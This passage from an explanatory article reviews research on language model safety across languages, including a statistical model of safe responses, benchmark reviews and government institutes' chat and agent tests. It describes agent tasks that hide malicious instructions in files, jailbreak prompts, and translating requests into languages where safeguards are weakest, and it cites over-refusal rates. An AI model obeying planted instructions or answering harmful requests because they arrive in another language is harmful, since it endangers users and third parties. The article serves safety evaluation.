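| δ_jL | How much safer (or less safe, if negative) this model is in this language | −0.2 |
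| β_i | Prompt hardness: how difficult it is to respond safely to this request in English | 0.5 |
| γ_L | Language-processing difficulty: the extra difficulty that this language adds to every request | 0.3 |
| τ_iL | Prompt-specific gap: the extra difficulty of this request in this language | 1.0 |
| α_i | How sharply this request separates safer models from less safe ones | 2 |

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero, so the invented model responds safely with probability σ(2 × (1.5 − 0.5)) = σ(2) = 88%. Suppose the other values are for Swahili. For a request with no gap of its own (τ = 0), the probability falls to σ(2 × (1.3 − 0.8)) = σ(1) = 73%. For a request with τ = 1, it falls to σ(2 × (1.3 − 1.8)) = σ(−1) = 27%.

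Zhang and colleagues estimate language-processing difficulty (γ), like everything else in the formula, only from whether responses were safe, so despite its name it is not a measure of comprehension. If models refused less in Swahili because developers had supplied no Swahili examples of refusal, γ would rise just as it would if the models could not read Swahili. The data also cannot fully separate γ from δ. Adding 0.1 to a language's γ and 0.1 to every model's δ in that language leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the division between them depends on assumptions made in fitting the formula.

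A similar ambiguity affects γ and τ. To resolve it, the team chose 40 "anchor" requests that seemed to behave most consistently across languages and held their τ close to zero. In a simulation where half the requests had gaps like those in the real data, 27% of the anchors chosen this way were unsuitable, compared with 50% of those chosen at random.

### Models that are less safe in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe responses more often in English than in any other language. These included all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Claude. The share is similar if each model is counted once, at its standard setting: six of 16. GPT models often showed the expected pattern, giving unsafe responses most frequently in Swahili or Javanese.

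The reversal is substantial in Grok. In DeepSeek, only about 3% of all responses were unsafe, so the differences between languages are probably small. These are the results for Grok, before and after the team excluded blocked responses and those that showed incomprehension:

| Language | Unsafe | Unsafe, after exclusions | Responses showing incomprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 22.3% | 0.6% |
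| Javanese | 15.4% | 16.1% | 4.0% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 15.0% | 1.8% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 12.5% | 0.7% |

A coreference gap could predict a safety gap in Grok only if Grok resolved pronouns better in Bengali than in English. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether it does, but it is very unlikely.

Incomprehension does not seem to explain the reversal either. Grok was safest in Bengali, where it hardly ever showed incomprehension. However, the audit could detect only obvious cases, such as a reply saying that the model could not read the language. It counted every refusal as a sign of understanding, so a model that refused a Javanese request after recognising only one alarming word would be counted as having understood it.

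The reversal may depend partly on which requests are used. With a second set, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English, but these included eight GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones. MultiJail's requests were translated from English, which may make them more effective in English, though Zhang and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely. They have no explanation of the mechanism.

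### Bad translations and single words

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether τ, the gap specific to one request in one language, comes from bad translation. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 40 of 945 translations poor or unintelligible, so most requests had little translation error.

Bad translation mattered more in extreme cases. In Bengali, a request to hot-wire a car became one about warming a car, and only 42.9% of the responses were safe. Some of the responses counted as unsafe may have answered the harmless question. In Chinese, a request about drugging someone's drink became a question about secretly drinking it.

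The hot-wiring request also distorts a broader finding. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest values of τ are more concentrated in physical types of harm, such as theft and weapons, than in abstract ones, such as discrimination. Among the 100 largest values, theft has 18 entries with an average of 4.0. At least eight of these are the hot-wiring request in different languages. Without those eight, the average for theft drops to 2.1, slightly below the 2.2 for discrimination. Weapons still average 2.7, so the pattern may be real, but the theft entries are weak evidence for it.

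If many failures depend on a single word such as "hot-wire", a coreference test is poorly suited to predicting them. Winograd-style puzzles mostly use everyday words, and their difficulty comes from how those words relate to each other. A model could solve every such puzzle in Bengali without knowing any Bengali slang for drugs.

### How well can a language predict safety?

Zhang and colleagues hid some of the results, fitted the formula to the rest and tried to predict whether the hidden responses were safe. They measured success by AUC, which here is the probability that a safe response gets a higher predicted score than an unsafe one.

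| Hidden results | Full formula | Simpler methods |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 0.939 | 0.894 for the best |
| All results in one language | 0.875 | About 0.5 for those based on language |
| All results for one family of models | 0.834 | 0.863 for the best |

The team calculated its headline figure of 0.940 by pooling the random tests instead of averaging them. Without τ, which represents the gaps specific to a request and a language, the figure falls to 0.888, so including them improves the predictions considerably.

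The formula has no data from which to estimate a hidden language's γ and τ, so it relies on each model's safety and each request's difficulty in the other languages. It still reaches 0.875. But if every model became equally less safe in the hidden language, the formula could miss the whole gap and still rank the responses well.

For a new family of models, a table of how often other models responded safely to each request in each language predicted safe responses better than the full formula. Using only the average safety of each language gave an AUC of 0.531, barely above chance. A coreference score averaged over models is also one number per language, so it could hardly have done better on these data. The average is uninformative partly because some models, such as Grok, have a reversed gap. A separate coreference score for each model in each language could be more useful, but Zhang and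 colleagues had no such scores.

### Where pronouns could matter

Harmful requests in standard tests usually state the harm explicitly, so a model rarely has to resolve a pronoun to recognise it. It might have to do so in a longer conversation. For example, a user might describe a dispute in which one woman has been threatening another, then ask for help finding "her" address. Whether the request is dangerous may depend on which woman the user means.

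Judge models could have the same problem. For example, a transcript of an AI agent handling a company's invoices might contain the sentence "The agent reported the supplier to the auditor because it had forged the invoices." A judge that takes "it" to mean the agent will flag an honest agent for fraud. With the opposite mistake, a judge could blame the supplier for something the agent did. The machine translation of WinoGrande into Estonian contains a similar mistake about the dog and the cat. Estonian also uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so a judge has fewer clues about who did what than in English.

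These links are plausible but untested. Zhang and colleagues had three judge models label the same 9,450 responses, and the judges disagreed about safety in 16.0% of cases in Javanese, 11.0% in Swahili, 9.5% in English and 7.3% in Italian. The higher rate in Javanese might come from misread pronouns, but it could equally come from unfamiliar words or badly written responses. To test this, researchers could write pairs of transcripts that differ only in who commits the harmful act, and check whether a judge confuses them more often in languages where it scores low on coreference.

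### A study that would answer the question

A direct study would test about 24 models on both coreference and refusals in about 12 languages, including several with very little text. The models should score at least 75% on coreference in English, so that their scores have room to fall in other languages. The coreference puzzles should range from easy to hard, to avoid a floor effect in languages where the models perform worse.

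Zhang and colleagues call for a safety test written by native speakers and comparable across languages, and say that no existing dataset fully meets their criteria. These aims conflict because items written separately in each language will not match. One solution is for native speakers of each language to write a share of the items, which translators then put into all the other languages. Researchers could then tell whether a model does worse in Swahili or only on translations. Different translators should handle the puzzles and the requests. If the same translator did both badly, the errors could lower both scores and create a false link between them.

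Every harmful request would need a harmless counterpart on the same subject, as with the registered and fraudulent charities in AfriGuard. Each model would respond to each request ten times, since Zhang and colleagues found that responses are less consistent in lower-resource languages. Native speakers would label a sample of responses in every language as refused, complied or unclear, to measure and correct the judge's errors.

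The analysis could build on item response theory. Zhang and colleagues point out that its simplest form is a type of mixed-effects regression, which means that researchers can add comprehension as another term:

P(refused) = σ(a_jL + b_i + H_i × (m_j + l_L + k × C_jL))

Here H_i is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, so everything in the inner brackets affects only harmful requests. C_jL is the model's chance-corrected coreference accuracy in the language. The other terms account for:

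- a_jL: how readily the model refuses anything in this language
- b_i: how often models refuse this particular request
- m_j: how much more the model refuses harmful requests than harmless ones
- l_L: how much the language changes that difference for all models

The question is whether k is above zero, which would mean that a model refuses more selectively in the languages it understands better. The terms m_j and l_L already account for models that are safer in every language and languages that are less safe for every model, so k depends on cases in which a model understands a language better or worse than the model's average and the language's average would suggest.

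Suppose that a is −3 in both languages, b is 0, m is 2, k is 4, and l is 0 in English and −0.5 in Swahili. If C is 0.7 in English and 0.3 in Swahili, the refusal rates on harmful requests are:

English: σ(−3 + 2 + 0 + 2.8) = σ(1.8) = 86%

Swahili: σ(−3 + 2 − 0.5 + 1.2) = σ(−0.3) = 43%

The value inside σ falls by 2.1, of which 1.6 comes from weaker comprehension and 0.5 from the language term, so in this example about three-quarters of the safety gap on that scale is associated with the coreference gap. If k were zero, the coreference score would not improve a safety prediction based on what researchers already knew about the model and the language.

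With 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, the refusal test would produce 24 × 12 × 400 × 10 = 1.15 million responses, fewer than Zhang and colleagues collected. The native speakers' time would probably be harder to find than the computing power.

Even a clearly positive k would not prove that understanding causes refusal, since developers may supply more refusal examples in languages their model already handles well. To test for a cause, researchers could train one copy of an open model on coreference puzzles in Amharic, a second on the same amount of other harmless Amharic text, and a third on Amharic examples of refusal. If the first copy became better at pronouns and also refused more harmful requests than the second, without refusing more harmless ones, better understanding would be the likely reason. If only the third copy became safer, the safety gap would be due to a lack of safety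 training in Amharic.

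## Who tests safety in lower-resource languages, and what do they report?

Most published research on language model safety covers only English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) measured this imbalance at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly body for language technology. They searched abstracts from 2020 to 2024 for the words "safe" and "safety", found nearly 300 papers, and recorded the topic and languages of each by hand. About 28% were not about language model safety, leaving a little over 200.

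In 2020, there were five more English-only safety papers than papers covering other languages. By 2024, the gap had grown to 83. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language. Swahili and Telugu appeared mostly in papers that studied many languages at once, and Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. Half of the English-only papers (50.6%) didn't state that they studied English, while every paper on other languages named the languages it covered.

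The count could be off in either direction. It would miss a paper on hate speech in Nepali if the abstract didn't contain "safe" or "safety". But Yong and colleagues chose ACL venues because they expected more linguistic diversity there than at the big machine-learning conferences, so English probably dominates even more elsewhere. The survey also stops before 2026, when Akinode, Anyanwu, Azime and their colleagues published their studies of African languages.

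### What the benchmarks contain

*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 27 safety benchmarks, which are fixed tests for comparing models. It also reviews ten benchmarks of general ability, chosen as examples of good method rather than as a representative sample. Only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks concentrate on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the other ten, though their selection makes this contrast less striking. Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and much of sub-Saharan Africa are largely missing from the safety tests.

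They scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine dimensions. These are the averages for the 27 safety benchmarks:

| Dimension | What earns a 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Disaggregated metrics | Full results and analysis for each language | 1.44 |
| Scarce corpora | A method for coping with the shortage of text | 1.33 |
| Native data | Mostly text that originated in the language | 1.07 |
| Cultural adaptation | A design that starts from the local culture | 0.96 |
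| Over-refusal | A measure of errors on harmless text | 0.93 |
| Local harm categories | Categories derived locally | 0.81 |
| Community validation | Speakers who take part throughout | 0.78 |
| Operational applicability | Use in a live service | 0.78 |
| Dialect and code-switching | Systematic tests of dialects or mixed languages | 0.44 |

When the second author independently scored 12 of the benchmarks, the two authors' scores matched exactly only 51% of the time, so small differences in the table mean little. The low score for dialects and code-switching (mixing languages within a conversation or sentence) is harder to dismiss, since 18 of the 27 benchmarks got a zero.

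Nearly every multilingual safety benchmark in the review publishes separate results for each language. The score for disaggregated metrics understates this because all seven benchmarks that scored zero cover only one language, so they have no languages to compare. Anyone who uses one of the multilingual benchmarks and reports only an average is choosing to omit the results for individual languages.

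One benchmark, RabakBench, tested the guard classifier WildGuard on languages used in Singapore. Its F1 score was 78.9% in Singlish, a local creole based on English, but 2.3% in Tamil. Another benchmark, CSRT, tested filters that block text a model rates as statistically unlikely, on the theory that attacks look unusual. The filters blocked 87.1% of *harmless* requests in Bengali.

Translated tests can also leave out kinds of harm. IndoSafety, which Aziz and colleagues used to test their repair, has seven categories specific to Indonesia that are missing from two of the best-known English-based lists of harms. These categories include regional separatism and distortions of Pancasila, the state philosophy.

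Systems can score higher in a lower-resource language than in English. In a hate-speech detection contest covering Assamese, Bengali, Bodo and English, the best system for Bodo reached an F1 of 0.85, against 0.81 for the best in English, even though Bodo has the least text of the four. The Bodo items were also the easiest on average, and annotators agreed on them most, so the higher score may be due more to the test than to the systems.

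### What an average can hide

Developers report their own safety tests in documents usually called system cards. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 highly ranked models whose developers had published such a report. Twenty of the models supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports mentioned multilingual safety training and red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model.

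That count dates from May 2025, and newer cards raise the same question of coverage. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. These results apply to Hausa speakers only if the tests included Hausa and the Hausa score was close to the overall one. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI was writing about alignment tests, but the same reasoning applies to languages.

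Outside testers can fill some of the gap. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), for example, includes tests in 18 languages. But testing many languages is of limited use without a score for each one. Here are two invented models, tested on harmful requests in ten languages. The tenth language accounts for 1% of all use, and the other nine make up the rest.

| Invented refusal rates | Nine languages | Tenth language | Plain average | Average weighted by use |
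|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 95% | 35% | 89.0% | 94.4% |
| Second model | 88% | 88% | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The first model looks safer on either average, although it answers nearly two-thirds of harmful requests in the tenth language. Weighting by use almost hides this problem. The weighted average fairly measures how often the model refuses overall, but it is a poor guide to whether the model is safe for people who speak that language.

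Yong and colleagues found a real case when they recalculated published harmlessness scores for four older chatbots in ten languages:

| Model | Average | Lowest score | Language with the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.6 | 62.6 | Bengali |
| PaLM-2 | 82.2 | 70.1 | Japanese |
| Llama 2 | 77.5 | 63.5 | Hindi |
| Vicuna | 69.3 | 18.4 | Bengali |

ChatGPT had the highest average, but Google's PaLM-2 did better in its weakest language than any other model did in its own. That language was Japanese, which has far more text than Bengali, so testing only the languages with the least text would have missed this weakness.

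Yong and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest score alongside the average. This helps because an average can hide a weak language, but the lowest score is biased downward. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in each of 20 languages, and a study uses 50 requests per language. By chance alone, the lowest of the 20 scores will typically be a little over 80%, and lower still with more languages. A full table of scores, with the number of requests in each language, avoids both problems and costs nothing extra to publish.

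### What government institutes found in chat models

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI, often called AI safety institutes. These institutes formed an international network in November 2024, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that in the network's pilot exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Llama 3.1 405B on tests that included a benchmark in 14 languages. But that benchmark measured general ability, not safety.

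The second exercise, led by Singapore's institute in early 2025, did test safety. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports the results. The institutes took 699 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). They translated these, in some cases only partly, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Singapore then ran the prompts on two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, and people in the participating institutes labelled the responses.

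The main measure was acceptability, meaning that a response was safe and relevant, though not necessarily a refusal. One model averaged 85.1% across the languages and the other 73.7%, but the report does not identify which model got which score. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within roughly 10 to 15% of it for both models.

That is far smaller than the refusal gaps of 40 to 93 points that Dahir found in Somali. The institutes used larger models and mostly better-resourced languages, included some innocent prompts, and counted any harmless answer as acceptable, not only refusals. The two results are therefore compatible, but neither is a good estimate of the other.

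Jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable responses to only about half of these prompts. In Swahili the two models differed by up to 31 points within a category, so the choice of model mattered more than the average drop from English to other languages. On privacy, though, English was 8 points behind the best other language for one model and 14 behind for the other.

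The human labels also served to check a judge model. In six languages, the judge disagreed with the humans on more than 5% of responses:

| Language | Judge disagreed with humans |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |

The most common cause of disagreement between the judge and the human was a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. The judge tended to pass these responses because of the warning. When asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test, one model advised consulting a professional but also explained what the sample would need. The judge passed this answer, which the human had marked as a failure.

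The table doesn't show which of these languages the judge is most proficient in. The Cantonese set, for instance, had no jailbreaking prompts, and those caused the most disagreement in every other language except English. Most languages also had few annotators, and each result comes from a single run.

Local law could also change which response was correct. One Cantonese prompt concerned copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the annotators were judging responses for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Eliot's copyright expired there in 2016, so a model could have helped without breaking Canadian law. The Canadian institute recommended considering local context when choosing prompts for future exercises.

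### Agents that can act

Unlike a chatbot, which only writes text, an agent can use tools, for example to read files, send emails or move money. The network's third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents in English and eight other languages: Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, all with simulated tools.

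The tasks came in three kinds:

- **The user asks for something harmful**, such as another person's chat history. The agent should refuse.
- **The user's request is innocent, but a file or web page contains a hidden malicious instruction**, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent should do the task and ignore the instruction.
- **The request is innocent but easy to carry out unsafely.** A user may ask the agent to post a batch of tweets, one of which contains a password. The agent should leave it out or ask.

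A larger closed model passed about 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and a smaller open one passed 14% to 35%. These rates are much lower than in the chat exercise, but they also count failures on innocent tasks, which an agent could fail by refusing or, in the third kind of task, by using a tool incorrectly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks.

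The two models did slightly better in English overall, with a combined pass rate of about 40%. The advantage appeared only in the larger model and varied by type of task. With 156 tasks, the sampling error on one model's pass rate is about eight percentage points either way, so many differences between languages could be due to chance. Translation added more noise, because the teams had to translate about 1,000 tools as well as the tasks. If a name changed in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail for reasons unrelated to safety.

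Languages differed most clearly in how well the judge models matched the human labels. One judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The judges were usually too lenient. In one task, a user told an agent to transfer money from stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as innocent. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the humans.

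Swahili had been among the languages with the least disagreement in the chat exercise. The models, tasks and judges all changed between the chat and agent exercises, so there is no way to tell which caused the difference. But a judge that passes a check on Swahili chat responses may be unreliable on an agent's actions in Swahili.

### Who runs the models

An institute can take part in a joint exercise without being able to repeat it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each of the ten member institutes did in the three exercises. Kenya, the only African member, translated and labelled Swahili material and wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but there is no record of its running a model. There is also no record of Canada, a high-income country, running one, so national income doesn't fully explain the division of work.

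Adan and colleagues also point out that the judges in the agent exercise did worst in the languages of participants with the least control over the test. No Indian institute took part, although the exercise included Hindi and Telugu. Adan and colleagues don't claim that the lack of control caused the judges' poor performance, and the chat exercise is a reason to doubt that it did, because the judge there did worst in Japanese even though Japan's institute ran its own tests.

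Control over computing and model access matters more for testing after the first evaluation. Adan and colleagues examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that all depended on temporary resources. One benchmark, IrokoBench, relied on five separate short-term sources of computing. None of the five general benchmarking projects documents access to a model before its release, or computing secured beyond the current project. Without such resources, a team that found failures in last year's model in Igbo may be unable to test this year's.

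Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after the one on agents, so governments' own results on safety across languages cover models from 2025 or earlier.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and the New Delhi commitments

Tests for the most dangerous capabilities are especially concentrated in English, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI developers. The brief covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and serious cyberattacks. It also reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks of any kind cover 10 to 20 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

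The brief recommends measuring uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it, instead of just counting refusals. Each language then needs its own baseline. If a web search in Tajik turns up little about pathogens, a mediocre answer from a model may help a Tajik speaker more than an English speaker. Useful technical knowledge may also exist mainly in languages other than English, so an English test can underestimate what a model can supply.

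It also advises testing the model and the finished product separately. If a chatbot answers a dangerous request in Khmer, the cause may be the model, the guard classifier in front of it, or both, and the fix depends on which. The Forum wants developers to validate judge models in each language and report results by language, dialect, type of harm and method of attack, not as one overall score. The advice is sound, but the brief contains no new test results and does not identify which Forum members already follow it.

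The Forum links its advice to the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026. It says the signatories recognise the need to strengthen models' multilingual capabilities and to develop evaluations for under-represented languages and cultures. Recognising a need is a weak promise, and the Forum's account includes no minimum number of languages or deadline for judging whether a signatory has kept it.

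The Forum cites AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. It covers Chinese, French and English, with plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. The additions would broaden its coverage, but none of the current or planned languages is African.

### Why not test every language?

There are good reasons to test only some languages. Careful work is expensive. RTP-LX, a toxicity benchmark in 28 languages, paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt its prompts. Qualified people can also be hard to find, and AfriHate, a collection of hate speech in 15 African languages, involved more than 20 institutions. A developer might reasonably prefer testing ten languages well to testing a hundred badly, especially when most of its users write in those ten.

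The argument about cost is weaker for ordinary refusal tests than it first seems. If adapting a prompt takes ten minutes, adapting 699 prompts, the size of the institutes' English set, would take about 117 hours per language and cost between $2,200 and $6,300 at RTP-LX's rates. Labelling the responses would add to the cost for every new model. A company that trains leading models could easily afford this for 50 languages, though a university group might struggle to.

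A language with few users in the data may still have many speakers. Mustafa and Wu note that researchers commonly class Bengali as low-resource although it has about 230 million native speakers. People may also avoid a chatbot that works badly in their language, so low use can be both a reason for neglecting a language and a result of that neglect.

The number of people who ordinarily use a language hardly matters for deliberate misuse, because someone who wants dangerous help can translate a request into the language where the model's safeguards are weakest, then translate the answer back. This works as long as the model writes that language well enough for the answer to be useful after translation. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends covering more languages in jailbreak tests than in other tests. For the other tests, it suggests tiers, with full testing in priority languages,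 basic testing in more languages, and a minimum level of safety in low-resource ones.

The shortage of people is a much stronger reason to limit language coverage when the tests concern weapons. A test of biological uplift in Amharic needs reviewers who know both the biology and the language, and the Forum adds that export controls may restrict who can see the material. Each extra translator or translation service could also leak dangerous details. Full coverage of such tests is therefore unrealistic for most languages.

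A basic refusal test doesn't need such expertise. Translating 50 harmful requests and 50 harmless counterparts would take about 17 hours and cost $320 to $900. With 50 harmful requests, the sampling error on a refusal rate is at most about 14 points either way. A test this size can't reliably detect a small gap, but it would easily reveal a 40-point drop like Gemma 2's in Somali.
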